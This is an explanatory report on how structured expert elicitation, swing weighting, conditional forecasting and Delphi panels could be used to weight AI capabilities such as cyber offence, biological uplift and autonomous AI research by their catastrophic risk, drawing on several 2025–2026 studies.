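# Using expert judgment to weight AI capabilities by catastrophic risk

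## What a risk weight is and how experts can be asked for one

AI developers and outside testers measure AI capabilities that could help cause a disaster, such as breaking into computer networks, guiding someone through making a pathogen, and doing AI research without human help. A weighted capability score combines several of these measurements into one number. A risk weight is the share of that number assigned to one capability based on the catastrophic harm it could add.

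There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate risk weights. When researchers lack such data, they usually turn to structured expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgments through a fixed, recorded procedure designed to reduce known biases. Nuclear regulators have used this method for decades, and AI risk researchers have more recently begun to adopt it.

### The weighted score

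Write c_i for a system's score on capability i, on a scale from 0 to 100, and w_i for the weight of that capability, with all the weights adding up to 1. The combined score is

S = Σ w_i × c_i

Suppose capability A is help with biological weapons and capability B is cyber offence. Model X scores 80 on A and 40 on B, while model Y scores 50 on A and 75 on B. With equal weights, Y looks more dangerous, averaging 62.5 to X's 60. If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, X scores 80w + 40(1 − w) and Y scores 50w + 75(1 − w). They tie when 30w = 35(1 − w), so w = 35/65, or about 0.54. If A's weight is higher than that, X looks more dangerous, even though the test scores haven't changed.

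The break-even figure also shows how precise the experts need to be. Two experts who put biology's weight at 0.6 and 0.8 disagree a good deal, but both rank X above Y. If they instead say 0.5 and 0.6, they nearly agree on the weight but rank X and Y in opposite orders. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, makes a related point that two whole risk models can give very different figures for expected damage and still rank the possible countermeasures in the same order.

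In an index of general ability, equal weights more or less avoid the judgment of how much each capability matters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% each in the firm's Intelligence Index, and it matters little whether science deserved 30%. In an index of danger, equal weights make a factual claim that one more point of cyber skill adds exactly as much catastrophic harm as one more point of biological skill. There is no particular reason to believe that. Equal weights also depend on how the list is divided. If an index has one test for cyber offence and one for biology, cyber's share is a half, but replacing the cyber test with three equally weighted ones raises it to three quarters.

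Whoever picks the weights, a weighted sum rests on two further assumptions. One is that every point on a scale matters equally, so that going from 30 to 40 in biology adds as much risk as going from 80 to 90. The other is that each capability adds to risk independently of the others. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, doubt the second assumption because a capability that is below the level of concern on its own may be above it in combination with another. A weighted score is therefore at best an approximation, and it works best for systems that do not differ too much from one another.

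### Why past data cannot fix the weights

An insurer can estimate how much river height and rainfall each contribute to flood damage by fitting a model to past floods. Jackson and colleagues use flood records as an example of the data that AI risk modelling lacks. The AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and any near misses are poorly documented. With no catastrophes in the data, every set of weights fits equally well.

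Smaller incidents can stand in for the large ones to some extent, mostly in cybersecurity, where there are many of them. But public databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out any part that AI played, according to Jackson and colleagues, even when other sources confirm it, and damage estimates for the same kinds of event vary widely between sources. To measure what AI added, researchers also need to compare attacks that used it with attacks that didn't, and the latter are getting harder to find as attackers adopt AI for ordinary work. Even a perfect record of ransomware would not show whether the skills that make ransomware profitable are the ones that would matter in an attack on a national power grid.

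Biology has the opposite problem of too few events. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. This bound helps rule out alarming estimates of the current risk, but it is of very little use for forecasting how much a more capable AI system would increase it.

Test scores cannot fill the gap either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, works out how hard each test is and how capable each model is on a single scale, using only a wide collection of existing results. But no quantity of such results would show that passing one test puts more lives at risk than passing another. Jackson and colleagues describe a capability as a source of risk that leads to harm only through somebody's intentions, a target and that target's defences.

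### Earlier uses of expert judgment

In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet war planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. This was the first use of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first, and about twice the lowest after five questionnaires. No such attack happened, so nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate as they converged. Most expert elicitation about catastrophes since then has the same problem.

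According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale attempt to split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them through a logical tree. Some of these events, such as pump and valve failures, happened often enough to count, but others had no track record. In 1990 the Commission completed a second large study, NUREG-1150, on severe accidents at five American plants. Reviewers had criticised an earlier draft for using expert opinion too loosely. For questions that neither experiments nor computer codes could settle, such as how a containment building would behave during a meltdown, the study team convened panels of specialists and trained them in giving probabilities. The team recorded each expert's answers and reasons separately, then averaged the answers,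 giving each expert equal weight.

The nuclear precedent applies only in part to AI. Assessors can still use data where they exist and recorded judgment for the rest. But nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended environments.

Governments have begun to ask for risk estimates without saying how to produce them. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act commits signatories that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code does not define those methods and that specialists have not agreed on a definition. They find the same gap in California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and in the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul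 summit. A risk estimate is not itself a risk weight, but a developer could calculate the weights by estimating the risk at two levels of each capability.

### Rating and comparing capabilities directly

The easiest way to get weights is to ask each expert to divide 100 points among the capabilities, which takes only minutes. However, the resulting weights depend on how each expert interprets the question.

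The question "How important is cyber?" has no definite answer unless it specifies which two levels of cyber skill to compare. In choosing a flat, for example, price hardly matters if the rents differ by ten euros a month, but it may settle the same person's choice if they differ by a thousand. An expert asked about cyber could be thinking of the step from no AI at all to a system that can shut down a power grid on its own, or of the step from this year's best model to next year's. Two experts with identical beliefs about the world could therefore give cyber quite different points, and the organisers would record a disagreement. People seem to be bad at correcting for this unprompted. In a 1993 experiment on weights of this kind, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people's ratings of importance changed too little when the range between the levels changed.

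Swing weighting, a technique from decision analysis, deals with the problem by specifying the levels in the question. The organisers first describe a low and a high level of every capability concretely. For cyber, the low level might be a system that finds only well-known kinds of bug, and the high level one that takes over a well-defended company network unaided. Each expert then imagines that every capability is at its low level and picks the one whose swing to the high level would add the most catastrophic harm. That swing gets 100 points, and the expert scores the other swings against it. If biology gets 100 and cyber gets 60, dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and model X then leads model Y by 65 to about 59. These weights are valid only for scores on which 0 stands for the low level in the question and 100 for the high one, so anyone who later switches to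 a harder cyber test has to ask the experts again.

In pairwise comparison, experts compare two capabilities at a time, and the organisers can describe the swings in the same way. In one version, experts say how many times worse one swing is than the other. The organisers can then check the answers for consistency. An expert who rates biology as twice as bad as cyber, and cyber as three times as bad as mass persuasion, should rate biology as six times as bad as persuasion. If the expert says "about double" instead, the organisers can ask why. The drawback is the number of questions, since n capabilities make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for ten capabilities.

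In the other version, experts say only which swing is worse, and a statistical model estimates the size of the difference. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice, assumes that the share of experts who choose i over j is w_i / (w_i + w_j). If 15 out of 20 experts choose biology over cyber, biology gets three times the weight. This method is doubtful for risk weights because the ratio reflects how many experts agree, not how much worse they think biology is. If all 20 thought biology only slightly worse, the model would still give cyber no weight.

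Large expert panels have already rated AI risks directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. Their ratings do not provide capability weights, because the experts estimated how bad each risk would be over five years of business as usual, not how much of the harm would come from AI getting better at a particular thing. A risk can be very severe even if no single capability on the list contributes much to it.

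### Forecasting harm at two levels of capability

Organisers can also avoid the word "importance". They name a harm and ask experts how likely it is if AI has reached a stated low level of a capability, and then how likely it is at a stated high level. Each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes something else is true. When the low level is having no AI system at all, the difference between the answers measures uplift, the increase in the chance or scale of harm when people have an AI system of a stated capability compared with not having it. When the low level is a weaker AI system, the difference measures the extra uplift from the stronger one.

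Weights follow from the gaps:

w_i ∝ Σ_h severity_h × [P(h | c_i high) − P(h | c_i low)]

The sum covers all the harms h that someone has thought to include. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each capability's result by the total for all capabilities.

In an invented example, an expert considers two harms over the next ten years: a man-made pandemic that kills 10 million people and an attack on infrastructure that kills 100,000. The expert believes that moving biological capability from low to high would raise the chance of the pandemic from 0.1% to 0.3%, which adds 0.2% of 10 million, or 20,000 expected deaths. Moving cyber capability from low to high would raise the chance of the infrastructure attack from 2% to 7%, which adds 5,000 expected deaths. It would also raise the chance of the pandemic slightly, from 0.1% to 0.15%, since a hacker might steal a laboratory's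 files, which adds another 5,000. Each capability's weight is its share of the 30,000 total, so biology's is 0.67 and cyber's is 0.33. Biology gets twice the weight even though its effect on the chance of the pandemic is only 1/25 the size of cyber's effect on the chance of the infrastructure attack.

Suppose the expert's beliefs stay the same, but the low level for cyber now stands for hacking tools that criminals already have. Moving from the low level to the high one might then raise the chance of the infrastructure attack from 6% to 7%, and that of the pandemic from 0.14% to 0.15%. Cyber's contribution falls to 2,000 expected deaths and its weight to about 0.09. The same expert could therefore be right to give cyber a weight of a third or a tenth, depending on what the low level stands for.

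The probabilities here are subjective. They express how strongly a person believes something, not a counted frequency, and one can think of them as the odds at which that person would consider a bet fair. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

Severity needs a common unit, and choosing one is a value judgment that technical expertise can't settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a dashboard of AI risk forecasts, treats 100,000 deaths and $220 billion of damage as equivalent for one of its thresholds, or $2.2 million per death. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, covers risks that could contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Using those figures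 as an exchange rate, which legislators did not intend, would value a death at $20 million. A cyberattack that causes only financial damage would then have about a ninth of the weight, relative to a pandemic, that it has at $2.2 million per death.

The size of event that counts as a catastrophe matters at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the threshold for its main forecasts at the death of 10% of the world's population. Cyberattacks could plausibly meet the Californian threshold, but few seem likely to kill that many people. A panel using the higher threshold would probably give less weight to cyber offence and more to biology and AI research, even with no new information about any of them.

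A risk weight also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. AI skills tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, and cyber and biological skill are presumably linked too, though more loosely. So a careful forecaster who hears "suppose AI reaches a high level in cyber offence" will infer that AI has also improved at biology, and will raise the forecast of a pandemic. Cyber's weight then includes risk that belongs to biology. The organisers can prevent this by specifying that everything else stays as it is, but then they are asking about a lopsided system that perhaps nobody will ever build. Where capabilities reinforce each other, it also matters whether the others are held at a low level or a high one. No wording avoids all of these problems, so it is probably sensible to state the assumption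 and ask again with a different one.

Two recent exercises collected conditional forecasts about AI. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of highly accurate forecasts. The participants estimated the chance of a rapid acceleration in AI progress, and of its effects on society, given several hypothetical test results. The Institute's own dashboard, which opened in September 2026, uses AI models as the forecasters. Their median forecast was that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would be 176 in March 2027. Each model gave a higher chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 when it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast range. For the group, the chance rose by a factor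 of 1.42. Applying that factor to the group's unconditional forecast of 0.47% gives roughly 0.67%.

A gap of 0.2 percentage points is the kind of quantity that goes in the formula's brackets. But it cannot produce risk weights, because the index is a single score for general ability and there are no separate capabilities to divide the weight among. The gap is also measured against the forecasters' overall expectation rather than a stated low level.

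### Estimating the steps of an attack

Few people have any feeling for the difference between 0.1% and 0.15%. The third way of asking spares experts such numbers, by having them estimate the parts of an attack and leaving the total to arithmetic. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, have set out the fullest version. Their model of an attack has four factors, and in simplified form

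expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × P(every step succeeds) × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI draws in another 50 groups, lets each group make 12 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 18%, the expected harm more than triples to $324 million a year, although none of these three factors has doubled. The uplift is the increase of $224 million a year.

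Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, using historical rates and incident reports. Then they describe a test task to experts and ask them to suppose that it is the hardest coding task an AI system can solve, meaning that the system solves it more than nine times in ten, does as well on easier tasks and mostly fails on harder ones. The experts estimate how likely it is that a cybercrime group with full access to that system could develop a given type of malware. They give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The researchers repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty, which makes each level of capability concrete. To get a risk weight, one would subtract the yearly harm at a low level of capability from the yearly harm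 at a high level, and use the difference in place of the sum in the formula.

Murray and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of breaking a question into steps. Someone who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often they do. A model that splits the question into steps covers only the routes its builders thought of. Each expert may also picture a different route at each step, in which case the combined figure describes no attack that anybody had in mind. There are also too many possible attacks to model them all. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and method for cyber offence alone, and they select a small set. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that models of this kind may only give a lower bound on the risk.

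A lower bound may be good enough for a single capability, but it is more awkward for weights, because a weight compares two totals. If researchers have modelled most of the important cyberattacks but only a few of the ways someone might start an epidemic, cyber's weight will be too high because people have studied it more. AI research capability fits this method worst. One of the main fears about it is loss of control, in which the AI system itself does the harm, and as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, such a scenario has no baseline without AI to measure against.

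### Whether any index uses such weights

As of December 2026, no published AI capability index appears to use risk weights elicited from experts, although several come close in some respect.

The nearest example of unequal weights with a stated reason is commercial. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes scores for particular professions, with each capability weighted by how often it comes up in that profession's work. Legal knowledge makes up 30% of the legal index and the use of business software 5%. Weighting by expected harm instead of frequency would produce a risk-weighted index, but expected harm can't be looked up the way frequency can.

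Indexes with "safety" in the name mostly measure something other than dangerous capabilities. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A model with strong biological skills can score very well on it by reliably refusing to use them for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses a panel of experts, but they assess how well eight companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also applies weighted criteria to the companies' safety policies rather than to their models.

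Groups that measure dangerous capabilities have generally reported the results separately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, covers seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks and uncontrolled AI research, and sorts models into zones within each area. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists results for each benchmark under nine risk areas. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' own safety policies, under which a model triggers stronger safeguards when it nears a threshold for a given capability.

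A good reason to keep capability scores separate is that a weighted sum lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. With equal weights, a system that scores 95 in biology and 5 in cyber gets the same 50 as a system that scores 50 in both. A biology threshold would catch the first system, as it should. A single score is more useful for following the overall trend or deciding which capability most deserves the next expensive round of testing. Separate thresholds still involve weighing capabilities against each other. A company that requires the same safeguards at a certain level of biological skill as at a certain level of cyber skill has in effect judged those levels to be about equally dangerous.

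## Delphi panels that rate many AI risks together

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a much larger version of the exercise that Dalkey and Helmer ran on Soviet bombing plans. Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts rated 24 AI risks on one scale, so their answers can be turned into risk weights, but those weights are nearly equal and the risk categories don't match the capabilities that people test.

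### How a Delphi study runs

Organisers first have to choose the experts, and in AI it is not obvious who they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of which safety arguments and scenarios AI experts find plausible, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who had worked on AI's harms, and required at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They found participants through their own database, colleagues and professional networks, and some people put themselves forward. In the two recruitment channels where the team could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and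 risk managers from banks, according to the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Only nine members said they worked at a frontier AI company.

No rule for panel size is well supported. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) list recommendations ranging from 5 to 60 people and find hardly any evidence for them.

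In the first round, each expert answers alone and anonymously. For each risk, Saeri's panel spread 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Giving 20 points to "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of that outcome. Experts could add written reasons. They answered once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective steps. The team deliberately left those steps vague, so two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

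Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The organisers then summarise the answers and send them back. Panellists never meet, so they learn about one another only through the facilitator. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, part of a forecasting textbook, attributes much of a study's chance of success to how well the facilitator works. Saeri's panel saw histograms of the ratings, the anonymous comments and, at least for some questions, an AI-generated summary of those comments. Panellists could then revise their earlier answers, which were already filled in on the form. This saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

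Facilitators usually stop when answers barely change between rounds. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For ratings of who was vulnerable to a risk and who was responsible for it, the team counted a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and enough of them fell exactly on it. For severity, they averaged the experts' distributions without applying a consensus test. Averaging keeps each person's uncertainty, but the published figure may not show that experts were widely split.

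### Accuracy and the pull of the group

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the technique on questions with known answers, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Students, mostly from UCLA, gave estimates, saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, and then answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed equally accurate on 80, so it improved in 64% of the cases where accuracy changed.

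That gain is real but modest, and the answers converged much more than they improved. Dalkey described two forces on a person's second answer, the "pull of the median" and a far weaker pull of the truth. In the first round, questions with a narrow spread of answers tended to have small errors, so agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. After feedback, the errors were larger than the same spread would have implied in the first round. A panel that has converged is therefore likely to look more accurate than it is.

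Part of the gain arose because students who kept their first answers tended to have been closer to the truth than those who changed theirs. When the students who changed shifted towards the median, the group as a whole moved closer to the better-informed students. It is hard to be confident that this works for catastrophes, because an expert who won't change his estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic may know more than the others or may simply be surer of himself. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists' confidence may signal status rather than expertise, and that pressure to agree persists even without face-to-face meetings.

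Some people barely respond to the group. Bolger and colleagues asked 252 people for yes-or-no forecasts on ten questions about current events, then showed each of them other people's answers and reasons, with twice as many disagreeing with them as agreeing. Participants changed only about one answer in ten, and the changes for better and for worse roughly cancelled out. Bolger and colleagues suspect their task or participants were responsible, because panelists outside the laboratory usually change their answers much more.

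Delphi's overall record is still favourable. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than simple averages of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Such experiments need questions whose answers can eventually be checked, so they support using Delphi on AI risks only by analogy.

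It is also unclear how much the written reasons add. In Dalkey's experiments, sharing people's reasons did not make the answers more accurate. However, the participants were estimating facts that none of them knew, such as the number of telephones in Africa, so they had little to argue about. Reasons might matter more when experts disagree about how an attack would work.

### The five highest-rated risks

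Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, counting negligible harm as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something the team considered equivalent, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table gives the top five risks under business as usual. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The last two columns give weights, calculated by dividing each published figure by the total for the five risks. Saeri and colleagues do not propose these weights.

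| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe [95% interval] | Weight from mean severity | Weight from chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 0.201 | 0.185 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 0.201 | 0.234 |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 0.200 | 0.200 |
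| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 0.198 | 0.142 |

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They thought pragmatic mitigations would help with all of them, but still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and unemployment with inequality (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

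### Why the weights are nearly flat

Weights based on mean severity are almost exactly a fifth each. This is partly because the table contains only the top five of 24 risks, but the scale also contributes a lot. Each level adds one point, although "substantial" harm means up to 99 deaths and "severe" harm up to 1 million. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance each to substantial and severe harm, while another gives 25% to each of the four levels from minor to catastrophic. Both have a mean of 3.5, but the first gives catastrophe no chance and the second gives it a one in four chance, which is the difference that matters most for risk weights.

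The chance of catastrophe is a better basis for the weights and spreads them out, from 0.14 to 0.24, but the intervals for all five risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the experts they had. The intervals therefore show how much the average might change with another set of similar experts, but don't account for the possibility that the experts are all wrong in the same way.

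The panel may see two risks differently even if their intervals overlap. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, or about 2.6 times its standard error if the two groups of raters are treated as independent. They are not quite independent, because some people rated both, but the panel probably considered false information less likely to cause a catastrophe. The gap between dangerous capabilities and the weapons and cyberattacks category is half a point, which is no basis for giving either more weight.

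The weights also depend on what governments do. Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities get 1.3 times the weight of competitive dynamics. Under pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, and the ratio rises to about 1.7.

A risk weight needs to reflect how severe a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is, but the panel's answers don't show this because the top level has no upper limit. An epidemic that kills 2 million people and one that kills 2 billion both count as catastrophic. If two risks each have a 20% chance of reaching that level but one would typically kill a thousand times as many people, giving them equal weights would be badly wrong.

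### Categories that do not separate capabilities

Even with a better scale and more precise numbers, the builder of an index could not use the panel's ratings to weight cyber offence against AI development, because both are in the same category. The panel's definition of "dangerous capabilities" covers deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Two experts could both answer 21.5%, one worrying almost entirely about hackers and the other almost entirely about AI systems that build better AI systems.

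The neighbouring category, "Weapons and cyberattacks", doesn't separate cyber from biology either. It combines malware with autonomous weapons and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Saeri and colleagues say that it covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and AI systems acting against their users' wishes. They accept that the two categories overlap in practice and that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could go in either, so adding the two weights would count such a case twice.

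The other three risks in the table are not capabilities. For example, no test of an AI model measures how fast companies are racing one another. "False information" here means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. A more capable system may well make fewer of them, and the risk would then need a negative weight.

The team had reasonable grounds for using broad categories. They took the list from an earlier review of 74 frameworks, which had sorted 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. The experts already had to rate two scenarios and the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors, so splitting the groups further would have made a long survey much longer. But because the categories are broad, weighting cyber offence, biology and AI research requires a new set of questions.

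### What counted as a catastrophe

Treating 1 million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm implies a value of $100,000 per death, compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's $2.2 million. This makes the financial threshold much easier to reach than the death threshold, which tends to raise the figures for cybercrime, fraud and unemployment.

The experts' comments suggest that this affected their answers. One wrote that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the catastrophic threshold, apparently after converting $100 billion over five years into $20 billion a year. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Some of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks must therefore come from the accumulated losses of ordinary crime, and some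 from attacks that kill on a huge scale. An index of catastrophic risk would presumably count only the large-scale attacks.

The team knew about the problem. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some existing harms exceeded that amount. This left no separate level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. They also acknowledge that the harms described at each level may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the scale.

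### Who rated which risk

Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts, and may be most worried about their own field. They also say that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

If self-selection raised every figure by the same proportion, the weights wouldn't change. But each risk had its own set of raters, so a difference between two risks is partly a difference between two groups of people. Under pragmatic mitigations, the 34 people who chose environmental harm as a specialism gave it a 12% chance of catastrophe, while a group of 125 gave AI pursuing its own goals a 9% chance. Environmental harm may be the greater danger, or those 34 people may be unusually alarmed.

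In one question put to the whole panel, each expert could choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%, disinformation and influence at 22.1%, and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities at 21.6% each. Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it ranked only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think of risks outside their own field for reasons other than severity, or that they care about things the severity scale misses. Weights based on these votes would give weapons and cyberattacks about a quarter more weight than dangerous capabilities, although experts rated the two equally severe.

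### An earlier survey of AI researchers

Saeri and colleagues write that few earlier surveys compared AI risks with one another. One that did was *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Its questions included how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The researchers answered once, without seeing anyone else's views.

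The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% said the same. Saeri's panel ranked the corresponding risks in the opposite order when asked about catastrophe, though the definitions differ because its "false information" excludes deliberate deception. The word "concern" probably also explains some of the reversal, since a harm that is almost certain can deserve great concern even if it is unlikely to kill a million people.

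## Estimating cyberattack success from AI benchmark results

The MIT panel's questions were too broad to separate cyber offence from biology. In two studies from 2025, researchers at SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts much narrower questions about how likely particular steps of an attack were to succeed if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem. A risk model can use the answers directly, but the experts disagreed sharply about how relevant solving test problems is to committing crimes.

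### The IDEA protocol

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the material and answer alone. They then look at one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Each expert then gives a second answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

Unlike the members of a classic Delphi panel, these experts talk to each other, and nobody tries to bring them to a consensus. They use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning. Not asking for agreement seems sensible, because participants in Dalkey's experiments tended to move their answers toward the median. But open discussion may bring back some of the social pressure that anonymity removes.

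For each quantity, the full IDEA protocol asks experts for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. People asked for a range they are 90% sure of usually make it too narrow. IDEA instead has experts choose a range and then say how sure they are of it. Suppose two experts both answer "30% to 60%", but one is 90% confident and the other only 50%. Without their confidence levels, the organisers would treat the two answers as equally certain, even though the second expert thinks the truth is as likely to be outside the range as inside it.

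In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues use the range to express an expert's uncertainty about an average, not the variation between attacks. An expert who estimates the average damage per attack at $50,000 to $200,000 may still believe that a few victims would lose $5 million.

### A pilot on one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the approach in a two-hour online workshop, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The experts judged only whether the group would succeed in making malware, given that the earlier steps had worked and the group had full access to an AI model. The organisers told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

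The organisers described the model's ability using Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" problems, which are security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each problem, and AI models rarely solve a problem that took humans a long time without also solving the quicker ones. The organisers picked five problems, with human times from 7 minutes to 5½ hours. For each one, they asked the experts for the group's chance of success if this was the hardest problem the model could solve. The experts had 7½ minutes to read and answer, 5 minutes to discuss and 2½ minutes to revise. They gave a single probability each time instead of the protocol's four numbers.

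Murray and colleagues report that the experts estimated the chance of success at 30% to 35% with models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The panel was very small. The organisers invited 20 experts, 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The researchers then excluded answers from two people who had misread the question. In the published table, only five people have answers for the three hardest problems. Their final answers for the hardest problem were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. None of these falls within the headline range of 40% to 65%.

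### Why the two groups drew apart

The five answers split clearly because the experts had worked in two separate groups. The organisers put people from the same organisation in different groups and included members from the public and private sectors in each. Both groups read the same documents. The table shows the average of each group's final answers, calculated from the published individual estimates.

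| Fastest human time on the problem | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. It also thought the harder puzzles came close to the complications of real malware development. Group B thought the puzzles were too isolated, because making malware for a real attack involves many problems that depend on one another. It reasoned that a model that solves them one at a time might add little to the overall chance of success. Group B also thought few people had the skill to get good work out of a model.

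These arguments are partly about different things, since group A's main point is about the attackers and group B's is about the test. A person could accept both and conclude that AI would help weak attackers with the puzzle-like parts of an attack but not with fitting them together. Group B's last point conflicts more directly with group A's, because the attackers with the most to gain from a model may be the worst at using one.

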